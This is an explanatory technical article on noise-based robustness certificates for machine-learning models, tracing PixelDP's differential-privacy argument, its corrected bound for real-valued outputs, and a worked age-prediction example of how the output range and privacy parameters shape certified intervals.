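# Noise-based robustness certificates for real-valued predictions and for text and categorical inputs

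## How random noise yields a guarantee for a classifier

A robustness certificate is a proof, for one input to a machine-learning model, that no change to that input up to a stated size can alter the model's answer. One family of methods, usually called randomized smoothing, obtains such proofs from random noise. The model runs on many randomly altered copies of the input, and the average or majority of the results becomes the answer. A small deliberate change to the input then has little effect, because the random changes are much larger. The technique dates from 2018 and 2019 and was first used for image classification, where inputs are arrays of pixel values and outputs are scores between 0 and 1. Researchers have since extended it to outputs such as ages, angles and bounding boxes, and to inputs such as word counts, categories and sentences. Most of the difficulties in these extensions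 trace back to some step in the original argument for classifiers.

### Attacks, distances and proofs

Certificates are a response to adversarial examples, which Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) illustrate with two well-known pictures in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*. In one, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after invisible noise is added. In the other, a few stickers on a stop sign mislead a neural network, though they would not confuse a human driver. Formally, for a model f and an original input x, an adversarial example is an altered input x' within a small distance of x for which f(x') differs from f(x).

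That definition needs a distance. For inputs that are lists of numbers the usual choice is a p-norm of the change v = x' − x:

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the p-norm adds up the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary distance. The ∞-norm is the largest change to any single entry. The 0-norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the entries that differ. A sticker is small in the 0-norm because it changes only a few pixels, though it may change them by any amount. A shift in lighting is small in the ∞-norm because it changes every pixel only slightly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale of the 2-norm using pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where a change of size 1.0 could move one pixel by all 255 brightness levels or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

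Many defences against such attacks are empirical. The most successful, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. A model that withstands one attack may still fail against a stronger one, as many empirical defences did soon after publication. A certificate rules out every attack within the stated distance, including those not yet invented. Certified defences before 2018 did this by analysing the network, for instance by tracking layer by layer which values an altered input could produce. They depended on details of the architecture and worked only on small networks.

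Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and that the certified prediction may already be wrong or the result of an attack. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which is certified everywhere but useless. Papers in the field therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the prediction is both correct and certified against changes up to a given size.

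### An image as a database

The first noise-based certificate that worked on large networks came from a field with no obvious connection to any of this. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, built a defence called PixelDP on a definition that cryptographers had devised to protect people's records in databases. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d' at most one unit apart and any set S of possible outputs,

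P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(A(d') ∈ S) + δ

In the standard setting, datasets one unit apart differ in one row. When ε and δ are small, the output is nearly as likely with a particular person's row as without it, so anyone who sees the output learns almost nothing about whether that row was in the data.

PixelDP applies the differential privacy inequality to a single image instead of a database. Pixels take the place of rows, and a p-norm replaces the count of differing rows. The inequality then limits how much a small change to the image can shift the distribution of the randomized model's outputs, which is close to what robustness means. This does not protect anyone's privacy or the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep-learning theory, calls this use of privacy "conceptual rather than sociological".

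Anything a program computes from the output of an (ε, δ)-private step, without going back to the original input, is also (ε, δ)-private. In *Differential Privacy*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) derive this property, called post-processing, from the definition. It holds because any event concerning the final answer is also an event concerning the private output, and the inequality already covers all such events. A designer can therefore add noise at one early point in a neural network without analyzing the millions of parameters after it, as long as no connection in the network bypasses the noise.

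### How much noise

Split the network into a first part g, which runs before the noise, and a remainder h, which runs after it. The randomized model computes h(g(x) + Z), where Z is random noise with mean zero. How much noise it needs depends on how strongly g can magnify a change in the input, and the measure of that is the sensitivity:

Δ = max ‖g(x) − g(x')‖ / ‖x − x'‖

Here the maximum runs over all pairs of inputs, and the two norms may differ. If the noise goes directly onto the pixels, g is the identity function, and its sensitivity is 1 when both norms are the same. If g is a linear layer, the sensitivity is a norm of its weight matrix. The bounds get looser deeper in the network, so Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early. They also had to limit the sensitivity during training, because otherwise the network learns to scale up the signal before the noise, which voids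 the guarantee.

Let L be the largest change the designer wants to cover. PixelDP offers two kinds of noise, both standard in the privacy literature.

The Laplace mechanism draws each coordinate of Z from a Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential, with standard deviation

σ = √2 Δ L / ε

where Δ measures the layer's output in the 1-norm. It gives (ε, 0)-privacy, with no δ at all. To see why, write the density of the noise as proportional to exp(−|z|/s), with s = ΔL/ε. Moving from x to x' shifts the centre of the noise by at most ΔL in the 1-norm, so the density at any point changes by a factor of at most exp(ΔL/s), which is e^ε. A bound that holds at every point holds for every set of outputs.

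The Gaussian mechanism uses normally distributed noise with standard deviation

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) Δ L / ε

where Δ now measures the layer's output in the 2-norm. It gives (ε, δ)-privacy for ε up to 1. Here δ cannot be zero. The ratio between two shifted normal densities grows without limit as one moves far enough out in the direction of the shift, so no factor e^ε covers every outcome, and δ has to make up the difference.

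The Laplace mechanism avoids δ, but its noise must scale with the size of the attacker's change in the 1-norm, which can be far larger than its size in the 2-norm. Suppose the attacker's changes are limited in the 2-norm and the noise is added directly to a 299 × 299 colour image, which has 268,203 entries. A change of size 0.1 in the 2-norm, spread evenly, can reach 0.1 × √268,203, or about 52, in the 1-norm. For ε = 1, the Laplace formula then requires a standard deviation of about 73 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, which would make the image unrecognisable. The Gaussian formula with δ = 0.05 requires about 0.25. The two mechanisms perform much more similarly against changes limited in the 1-norm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, Lecuyer and colleagues found Laplace noise somewhat better at low noise levels and Gaussian noise better at higher ones.

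In both formulas, σ depends on the ratio L/ε, so for a fixed amount of noise, doubling the attack size L doubles ε. The same network can therefore yield certificates of different sizes for different inputs.

### From private scores to a stable answer

Differential privacy limits changes in probabilities, but PixelDP classifies by average scores, so the argument still needs a bound on averages. Suppose every output of A lies between 0 and b. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under its tail probabilities, that is, under the probability that it exceeds t, as t runs from 0 to b:

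E A(x) = ∫₀ᵇ P(A(x) > t) dt

For each t, "the output exceeds t" is an event like any other, so the privacy inequality applies to it:

E A(x) ≤ ∫₀ᵇ [e^ε P(A(x') > t) + δ] dt = e^ε E A(x') + bδ

The factor e^ε is the same for averages as for probabilities, but δ is multiplied by b because the integral adds it at every level the output could reach. The proof assumes that outputs are never negative, so real-valued predictions that can fall below zero need a separate bound.

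For a classifier, each label's score lies between 0 and 1, so b = 1. Write T for the average score of the top label at x and R for that of the runner-up. The bound works in both directions, because x and x' are interchangeable in the definition. Applied to the top label, it says that the score at x' is at least (T − δ)/e^ε. Applied to any other label, it says that the score at x' is at most e^ε R + δ. The answer cannot change as long as the first quantity is larger than the second, and rearranging gives the test:

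T > e^(2ε) R + (1 + e^ε) δ

An input that passes keeps its label under every change of size up to L. The factor e^(2ε) appears because the attacker may lower the top score and raise another label's score at the same time.

The test is demanding. Lecuyer and colleagues trained their networks with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, and at those values the top score must exceed 7.4 times the runner-up plus 0.19. Scores of 0.9 and 0.05 pass comfortably, but 0.9 and 0.1 just fail. An input that fails at the full size L may still pass at a smaller one, because with the noise fixed, a smaller L means a smaller ε and an easier test. PixelDP therefore searches for the largest L at which the input passes and reports that as its certified radius.

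### Why δ is not the chance of being wrong

People who know δ from the privacy literature tend to read it as the probability that the guarantee fails. Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, traces this reading to an example: an algorithm that publishes a random fraction δ of the records in full satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, even with ε = 0. The definition therefore allows a disaster with probability δ, although Canonne adds that the mechanisms used in practice do not behave like this.

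The worst case matters less for a certificate because the classifier's answer depends on an average and no score can exceed 1. If some outputs become more likely by δ beyond what e^ε accounts for, this moves the average by at most δ, which the last term of the test already includes. An input that passes the test with the true average scores is therefore certainly robust whatever the value of δ, although a larger δ makes the test harder to pass.

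What can make a certificate wrong is sampling. Nobody can compute the average score of a large network under noise exactly, so PixelDP estimates it from a finite number of noisy runs. With n runs, K labels and confidence η, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding puts every true average within

√( ln(2K/(1 − η)) / (2n) )

of its estimate. The test then uses the lower end of this interval for the top label and the upper end for the others. With ten labels, 300 runs and 95% confidence the margin is 0.10, and to shrink it to 0.01 takes about 30,000 runs. So Monte Carlo error, unlike δ, is a real failure probability, and more computing time reduces it. Lecuyer and colleagues found that about 300 runs were typically enough to certify a prediction, at 42 times the cost of a single run.

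"Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy" applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, without retraining a large classifier from scratch. It put the noise inside a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and placed the auto-encoder in front of Google's existing Inception-v3 network. Ordinary accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and certified accuracy was 59% for 2-norm changes below 0.09. No earlier defence had certified anything at that scale, but 0.09 is a small distance. It allows an attacker to change one colour value by about 23 of its 255 levels, or all 268,203 values by less than a twentieth of a level each.

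### The tight radius

PixelDP's guarantee was correct but loose: the smoothed model was always more robust than the certificate indicated. Within a year Cohen and colleagues had replaced it with the best guarantee possible for Gaussian noise. They add the noise directly to the input and let the base classifier vote, so that the smoothed classifier returns whichever label the base classifier gives most often. Let pA be the probability of the top label under noise and pB that of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change whose 2-norm is below

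σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84, because a standard normal variable falls below 0.84 with probability 0.8.

The proof uses the worst base classifier compatible with the observed votes, meaning the one that returns the top label with probability pA around x but as rarely as possible around x'. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis testing, this classifier splits the input space in two with a flat boundary perpendicular to the line from x to x'. If r is the distance between the two inputs, the top label's share around x' is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two values are equal exactly when r is the stated radius.

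No larger radius is provable from pA, pB and σ alone, because the worst-case classifier could exist. A particular network may still be far more robust than its certificate. For example, Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer for every input, yet the formula can give it a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

With pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.2, PixelDP's privacy argument certifies a radius of about 0.235σ, while the formula of Cohen and colleagues certifies 0.84σ. Their radius is larger because it concerns only events with the probabilities actually observed, whereas an (ε, δ) guarantee has to hold for all events at once, likely or unlikely. In the abstract for their conference talk, Cohen and colleagues report 59% certified accuracy on ImageNet for changes below 57/255, or about 0.22, where PixelDP had reached the same accuracy at 0.09. The base networks differ,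 so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the formula.

The certified radius is still subject to Monte Carlo error. The procedure uses 100,000 noisy runs per image, which take about 110 seconds on ImageNet, and allows a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius that is too large. Sampling also limits how large a radius can be certified. Even if every run returns the same label, a finite sample cannot show that pA equals 1, and certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 unanimous runs.

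Cohen and colleagues dropped differential privacy from the argument, and their radius became the standard for image classifiers. Later work has returned to differential privacy in sharper forms. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) restates smoothing certificates in terms of f-differential privacy, which replaces the single pair (ε, δ) with a curve describing how well any test could tell two inputs apart. The link between privacy and robustness was therefore sound, and PixelDP's radius was weak because it summarised the noise with two numbers.

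### Beyond images

PixelDP's looser argument has an advantage for real-valued outputs and text because very little of it depends on images, or even on classification. In one paragraph of their analysis section, Lecuyer and colleagues write that the method applies to any task in which one can measure changes to the input in a meaningful p-norm and bound the sensitivity to those changes at some layer of the network. Their examples are a limited change to a word-frequency vector and a change of class in a categorical attribute. They also include regression, which predicts a real number instead of a label, provided that the output is bounded or δ is zero. They tested none of these extensions, and all five of their datasets consist of images.

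Anyone extending the method first needs a distance on inputs that reflects what an attacker can do. Images have several such distances, and the choice matters because a certificate in one norm converts badly into another. Earlier defences had certified ∞-norm changes of 0.1 on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. A 2-norm certificate would need a radius of 2.8 to imply the same guarantee, which Lecuyer and colleagues said was an order of magnitude beyond what PixelDP could achieve. Sentences and categorical fields, such as marital status, have no ready-made distance.

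The noise then has to match that distance, so that whenever two inputs are close, their randomized versions are hard to tell apart. Gaussian noise does this for the 2-norm and Laplace noise for the 1-norm, but adding either to a word is meaningless. Randomization doesn't have to involve adding numbers, however. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes Gaussian noise as one instance of smoothing, which in general consists of a random distribution around each input and a rule that turns the distance between two such distributions into a limit on the change in the output.

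Last, the guarantee requires an aggregate of the noisy outputs whose movement can be bounded. A classifier meets this requirement easily because its scores cannot exceed 1 and a certificate only has to keep the top label ahead of the runner-up. A predicted price or position has no runner-up, and its average moves a little under almost any change to the input. A certificate therefore has to bound how far the average moves, and the term bδ in that bound grows with the range of values the model is allowed to produce.

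## PixelDP's bound for real-valued outputs and the error in its first version

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) wrote in the first version of the PixelDP paper, *On the Connection between Differential Privacy and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, that the method could handle regression, but they gave no formula. Their certificate in that version used the probability that the noisy network returns each label, which the privacy inequality limits directly. Later versions used average scores instead, which required a bound on averages. The October 2018 version states one for outputs in any interval [a, b] and uses it to extend PixelDP to regression, but the bound is false when outputs can be negative. The fourth version, from May 2019, gives a corrected bound in an appendix.

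### The sign error

In the October 2018 version, Lecuyer and colleagues state that if A is (ε, δ)-differentially private and all its outputs lie in [a, b], then for any x and x' at most one unit apart

E A(x) ≤ e^ε E A(x') + (b − a)δ

With a = 0 this is the bound from the classifier argument, which is correct. The proof there wrote the average as the area under the tail probabilities, and the October version tries to do the same for outputs of either sign. For such outputs the average is a difference of two areas:

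E A(x) = ∫₀ᵇ P(A(x) > t) dt − ∫ₐ⁰ P(A(x) < t) dt

The published proof adds the second integral instead of subtracting it. With both integrals added, the privacy inequality can be applied to each in the same direction. This gives the factor e^ε, and δ accumulates over the length of the interval to give the term (b − a)δ. But the sum of the two integrals is the average of |A(x)|, not of A(x), so the proof establishes a valid bound on the average absolute value of the output.

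A model that returns −1 for every input refutes the lemma. Its output does not depend on the input at all, so it is private with δ = 0 and any positive ε. The lemma would require

−1 ≤ −e^ε

which is false for every ε above 0. The factor e^ε is there to loosen the bound, and for a positive average it does. Multiplying a negative average by e^ε makes it more negative, so the upper limit moves down, past the value it should contain.

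The mistake is easy to notice with a constant output, but harder when the noisy outputs have both signs and a positive average. Suppose the model returns 11 and −9 equally often at x, for an average of 1, and is private with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. The October lemma bounds the average at x' by e^0.1, or about 1.11. But the probability of −9 can fall from 50% to 45.2% and that of 11 can rise to 54.8% without violating the privacy guarantee, since neither changes by more than a factor of e^0.1. The average at x' is then 1.95, which exceeds the lemma's bound, so a certificate based on the lemma would be wrong despite looking reasonable.

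The error did not affect PixelDP's results for classifiers. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, so the integral over negative values is zero and its sign makes no difference. The experiments used either the network's label probabilities or, in a variant, a score of 1 for the winning label and 0 for the rest. Neither can be negative, so no experiment in the paper could have exposed the error. The error would have mattered if the classifier had averaged the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities, because those can be negative. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the robustness test requires the top score to exceed 7.4 times the runner-up. Two labels tied at −1 would wrongly pass, because −1 is greater than −7.4.

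Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge the error in the May 2019 appendix, and their main lemma now covers only outputs in [0, b]. That is enough for work limited to classification. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026), for instance, restates the bound only for outputs in [0, 1].

### The corrected bound

The appendix handles negative outputs by splitting the output into two parts that are never negative. Let a ≤ 0 ≤ b, and define

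A₊(x) = max(0, A(x))

A₋(x) = −min(0, A(x))

An output of 7 gives A₊ = 7 and A₋ = 0, and an output of −7 gives A₊ = 0 and A₋ = 7. A(x) always equals A₊(x) − A₋(x). Both parts are computed from the private output alone, so both are (ε, δ)-private by post-processing. A₊ lies in [0, b] and A₋ lies in [0, −a], where a is negative, so the bound for non-negative outputs applies to each.

For the positive part it gives an upper limit at x':

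E A₊(x') ≤ e^ε E A₊(x) + bδ

The same bound with x and x' exchanged reads E A₊(x) ≤ e^ε E A₊(x') + bδ. Solving it for the term at x' gives a lower limit:

E A₊(x') ≥ e^(−ε) E A₊(x) − e^(−ε) bδ

For the negative part, −a takes the place of b:

E A₋(x') ≤ e^ε E A₋(x) − aδ

E A₋(x') ≥ e^(−ε) E A₋(x) + e^(−ε) aδ

(The paper's proof misprints A₊ for A₋ on the right of the last line. The lemma itself is unaffected.)

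It remains to subtract. The average at x' is E A₊(x') − E A₋(x'), which is largest when the positive part is as large as possible and the negative part as small as possible. Taking the upper limit of the first and the lower limit of the second gives

E A(x') ≤ e^ε E A₊(x) − e^(−ε) E A₋(x) + bδ − e^(−ε) aδ

and the opposite choice gives

E A(x') ≥ e^(−ε) E A₊(x) − e^ε E A₋(x) − e^(−ε) bδ + aδ

These two lines are Lemma 2 of the corrected paper. Because a is negative or zero, every term containing δ widens the interval. For the constant output of −1, with δ = 0, the lemma places the average at x' between −e^ε and −e^(−ε), an interval that contains −1. For the model that returns 11 and −9, the upper limit is 2.01, just above 1.95, the highest average that differential privacy allows.

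Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one shows what determines the width of the interval:

(e^ε − e^(−ε)) × E|A(x)| + (1 + e^(−ε))(b − a)δ

The bound again includes the length of the output range, b − a, multiplied by δ as in the faulty version. The other term depends on the average absolute value of the output, so the average prediction alone is not enough to compute the bound. For example, two models can both average 0 at x, one because it always returns 0 and the other because it returns 50 and −50 equally often. With δ = 0, the lemma shows that the first model's average cannot change, while at ε = 0.1 it only limits the second model's average to an interval about 10 units wide.

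The width also depends on where the scale places zero, which for many quantities is a matter of convention. Suppose a model predicts temperature with δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, its average output is 20 °C, and it never returns a value below 0 °C. In degrees Celsius, the upper limit is 20 × e^0.1, or 22.1 °C. In kelvins, the same average is 293.15 K and the upper limit is 324.0 K, which is 50.8 °C. Both limits are valid, but the one computed in kelvins is much looser and so less useful.

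The designer can choose a better zero by subtracting a constant c from every output. This subtraction is another computation on the private output, so Lemma 2 also holds for A − c, and c can be close to the prediction. If the noisy temperatures are distributed symmetrically around 20 °C and differ from it by 2 degrees on average, measuring from c = 20 lowers the upper limit to 20.2 °C. The first term of the width then depends on how far the noisy outputs scatter around the prediction. The second term does not change, because b − a stays the same.

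### Why a positive δ needs a bounded output

If the range [a, b] is infinite, the terms containing δ are infinite too. No proof could avoid this when δ > 0, because the privacy definition doesn't limit the size of rare outputs. Suppose a model always returns 0 at x, but at x' it returns 0 with probability 1 − δ and some large number M with probability δ. The probability of any event differs by at most δ between x and x', so the pair satisfies the privacy inequality even with ε = 0. But the prediction, which is the average output, moves from 0 to δM. If δ = 0.001 and M is one million, it moves by 1,000.

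The problem in this artificial example also arises with Gaussian noise. Suppose normal noise with standard deviation 1 is added to a single number, and the base model returns a huge constant if the noisy input exceeds 10 and 0 otherwise. The constant can be chosen so that the average output is exactly 1 when the input is 0. Moving the input from 0 to 1 makes the noisy value nearly 15,000 times as likely to exceed 10, so the average output rises from 1 to nearly 15,000. Raising the threshold increases this jump without limit. So when outputs are unbounded, the average at x alone does not bound the average at x' under Gaussian noise.

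Laplace noise gives such a limit for non-negative outputs because no event becomes more than e^ε times as likely, however rare it is. With δ = 0, a and b drop out of Lemma 2, which then holds for unbounded outputs as long as the averages of A₊ and A₋ are finite. As with classifiers, however, Laplace noise must be much larger to protect against changes limited in the 2-norm.

### The recipe for regression

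Lecuyer and colleagues turn the lemma into a procedure with three steps.

1. Choose the noise to suit the output. If the output is unbounded, δ must be 0, for example with the Laplace mechanism. If it is bounded, a positive δ is allowed. The bounds may come from the task itself, or the designer may truncate the output to a large range and use a comparatively small δ.
2. Run the noisy model many times and estimate the averages of A₊ and A₋ separately, each with a margin for Monte Carlo error.
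3. Bound each part with the privacy inequality and combine the results as in Lemma 2.

Truncation keeps the certificate valid because it acts on the output after the noise is added. The range must be fixed in advance, since a range that depended on the original input would let information about that input bypass the noise. The certificate applies to the average of the truncated outputs, which can differ from the untruncated average. A wide range makes that difference small but increases the δ term in the bound, which is why the recipe pairs a wide range with a small δ. In the Gaussian formula, the noise grows with the square root of ln(1.25/δ), so a much smaller δ requires only moderately more noise.

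For the second step the paper suggests either Hoeffding's inequality, which PixelDP also uses for classifiers, or an empirical Bernstein bound. Applied to A₊ and A₋ together, Hoeffding's inequality gives the positive part a margin of

b × √( ln(4/(1 − η)) / (2n) )

for n runs and confidence η, and the negative part the same margin with −a in place of b. The output range thus enters the certificate a second time, through sampling, even if δ is 0. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance of the sampled outputs and depends less on the range. It suits a model whose noisy predictions cluster in a small part of a wide interval.

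Both inequalities assume bounded outputs. Lemma 2 with δ = 0 holds for the true averages of unbounded outputs, but estimating such an average from a finite sample with a guaranteed margin of error requires some further assumption. An output that occurs once in a thousand runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300 runs. If its value is one million, it contributes 1,000 to an average that the sample may put near 0. Rare large values also rule out a positive δ, because the privacy inequality then no longer limits their effect on the average. Certifying a model's predictions by sampling therefore requires known bounds on its output, or some other limit on its rare large values, even if the model uses Laplace noise.

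The third step computes the upper end of the certified interval from the high estimate of A₊ and the low estimate of A₋, and the lower end from the low estimate of A₊ and the high estimate of A₋. The lemma is stated for changes of size 1, and scaling the noise extends it to other sizes, as it does for classifiers.

Whether the resulting interval is narrow enough depends on the task. Lecuyer and colleagues ran no regression experiment, so they never had to pick an output range, a δ and an acceptable interval width for an actual prediction.

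## What the output range and δ cost: an age prediction worked through

Lecuyer and colleagues leave the output range and δ to the designer, and a hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Its figures come from applying published formulas, not from an experiment. Suppose a model estimates a person's age from a photograph, always giving a value between 0 and 116. The designer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the pixels, runs the model on many noisy copies and reports the mean estimate. For one photograph, the noisy estimates are roughly normal, with mean 30 and standard deviation 5. An attacker may change the photograph by 0.2σ in the 2-norm, which is 0.05 when σ = 0.25 and pixel values range from 0 to 1. The question is how high the attacker can push the mean.

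One model that fits the description is linear in the pixels. Its noisy estimates have a standard deviation of 5 years because a change of size σ in the most sensitive direction moves the estimate by 5 years. A change of 0.2σ therefore moves it by at most 1 year, to 31. (About one noisy copy in a billion would get an estimate below 0, which makes no practical difference.) Since this model is possible, no valid upper bound can be lower than 31. The certificates below range from 31 to 79 for the same photograph, noise and attacker.

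### One pair of privacy parameters

No age is negative, so the negative part in Lemma 2, the corrected PixelDP bound, is zero, and the upper limit on the mean reduces to

30e^ε + 116δ

The noise is already fixed, so choosing δ also determines ε. Solving PixelDP's Gaussian formula for ε, with the noise on the pixels and an attack of size 0.2σ, gives

ε = 0.2 × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

| δ | ε | 30e^ε | 116δ | Upper limit on the mean |
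|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | 79.1 | 0.0 | 79.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.87 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.76 | 63.8 | 0.1 | 64.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 55.9 | 1.2 | 57.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.55 | 51.8 | 3.5 | 55.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 49.8 | 5.8 | 55.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 47.0 | 11.6 | 58.6 |

A small δ makes the range term negligible but raises ε, and e^ε multiplies the whole prediction. A large δ lowers ε, but every 0.01 of δ adds more than a year to the upper bound. The bound is lowest near δ = 0.03, at about 55 years. Database designers prefer a δ of 0.00001 or less because in privacy δ can be the probability of a disastrous breach. Using that δ here would raise the bound by 24 years.

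Even an upper bound of 55 is close to useless. It does not rule out a tiny change to the photograph raising the predicted age of a 30-year-old to 55, even though the linear model's prediction moves by just one year.

### Moving the zero

Much of the excess comes from measuring ages from birth. As with the temperatures in kelvins, the bound tightens when the zero lies near the prediction, so let the designer subtract 30 from every age. The shifted outputs lie between −30 and 86, and their positive and negative parts each average 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Adding the 30 back at the end, the upper limit becomes

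30 + 1.99(e^ε − e^(−ε)) + (86 + 30e^(−ε))δ

With δ = 0.03 this is 35.4, twenty years below the earlier figure. The best δ is also lower. The ε term is now small and the range term has hardly changed, so accepting a larger ε in exchange for a smaller δ reduces the total. The minimum is about 33.3, near δ = 0.003.

The designer may choose the zero freely because it appears only in the proof. The model still reports the mean age, and an attack moves that mean by the same number of years wherever the scale starts. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, also use the fact that adding a constant to every output changes the averages at x and x' equally and leaves their difference unchanged. The zero may even depend on the photograph, because Lemma 2 compares x and x' on one common scale.

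The zero need not be exactly at the mean either. At δ = 0.003, a zero at 25 gives a bound of 36.0 and one at 32 gives 33.0, slightly better than a zero at the mean. But the designer should choose the zero on separate samples, because the inequalities that turn a sample average into a guaranteed interval assume a quantity fixed before the runs began. Each candidate zero defines different positive and negative parts, so a designer who tries fifty of them on one set of runs and keeps the lowest bound is partly selecting for lucky noise, and the stated confidence no longer holds. A hundred preliminary runs locate the mean to within about a year, which is accurate enough, and fresh runs can then supply the estimates for the certificate.

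The designer can choose δ without this precaution. Once the zero is fixed, the same two intervals for the averages work for every δ, so the designer can compute the bound for each δ from the same runs and keep the best one.

### The whole curve

The other source of excess is the formula that links ε to δ. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that it demands far more noise than privacy requires, especially when ε is small. The classical proof looks at the outputs that are more than e^ε times as likely under x as under x', and requires their total probability under x to be at most δ. This is stricter than the definition, which lets the designer first subtract e^ε times the probability of the same outputs under x'. The proof then replaces a normal tail probability by a rough upper estimate. Balle and Wang drop both shortcuts. For noise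 added directly to the input and an attack of size r, the smallest δ that goes with a given ε is

δ(ε) = Φ(r/(2σ) − εσ/r) − e^ε Φ(−r/(2σ) − εσ/r)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The condition is exact: a smaller δ would be false.

The two formulas differ most at ε = 0, where the classical one requires infinite noise and the exact one gives δ = 0.080, the total variation distance between the two distributions of noisy photographs. The bound on the mean is 30 + 116 × 0.080, or 39.2. This crude calculation doesn't involve ε, yet its bound is 16 years tighter than the best one in the earlier table.

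| ε | Smallest δ | Limit with zero at 0 | Limit with zero at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0797 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.0586 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| 0.11 | 0.0385 | 38.0 | 34.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.0184 | 38.8 | 32.8 |
| 0.37 | 0.0030 | 43.8 | 31.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 49.5 | 32.1 |

All six rows describe the same Gaussian noise. This noise satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, known as its privacy profile, and each pair yields a valid bound. Choosing δ in advance uses only one point on the curve. A designer who uses the whole curve doesn't have to choose δ and can take the lowest bound that any point gives.

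When only the mean m and the range [a, b] are known, a closed formula gives the result of that search directly:

a + (b − a) × Φ(Φ⁻¹((m − a)/(b − a)) + r/σ)

For the photograph this is 116 × Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.259) + 0.2), or 37.96, which agrees with the row for ε = 0.11. Replacing 0.2 with −0.2 gives the lower limit, 23.0. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) obtains the bound by rescaling the output to between 0 and 1 and applying a known result for classifiers.

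This is the best bound that the mean and the range alone can give, because some model reaches it. That model returns 116 for every noisy photograph on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other side. If 25.9% of the noisy copies fall on the side of 116, the mean is 30. Moving the photograph by 0.2σ straight towards the boundary raises that share to 32.7% and the mean to 38. The model is the worst-case classifier of Cohen and colleagues with two ages in place of two labels. At its boundary, a noisy photograph is e^0.11 times as likely after the attack as before, so the row for ε = 0.11 reaches the optimum.

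The effect of an attack also depends on where the mean lies in the range. The same attack could add 9.2 years to a mean of 58, the middle of the range, but only 2.5 years to a mean of 5, because a model that averages 5 can't return 116 very often.

### Two theories of the curve

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, reach the same kind of bound through f-differential privacy, which describes noise by how well any test could tell x from x'. A test sees one noisy result and guesses which input produced it. Let α be its rate of false alarms, the share of cases in which it guesses x' although the input was x. The function f(α) is the lowest rate of missed detections that any test with that α can achieve. For Gaussian noise

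f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ)

so the test detects x' with probability at most 1 − f(α), which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + r/σ). For a classifier, the test is simply whether the model returned a certain label, and Lyu and colleagues recover the radius of Cohen and colleagues exactly. They also remark that the test need not answer yes or no and may return any number between 0 and 1. An age divided by 116 is such a number. Its average at x is 0.259, which takes the place of α. Its average at x' is then at most 0.327, and multiplying by 116 gives 38 again.

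*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* proves that the function f and the privacy profile can each be derived from the other, so a designer can start from whichever is easier to compute. It also searches over ε separately for the top label and the runner-up, because the best ε can differ between them. For an age prediction, the best ε can likewise differ between the upper and lower limits, so each limit gets its own search.

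Keeping the curve has a further advantage when a model looks at its input more than once. Under Gaussian noise, two looks with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ are together as revealing as one look with standard deviation

1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

even if the second look depends on what the first one found. Lyu and colleagues use a first noisy look to decide which parts of an image matter and a second one to classify it. This raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on a benchmark that places small images on large backgrounds, and certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 points. All their experiments were on classification, but nothing in the composition rule depends on the type of output.

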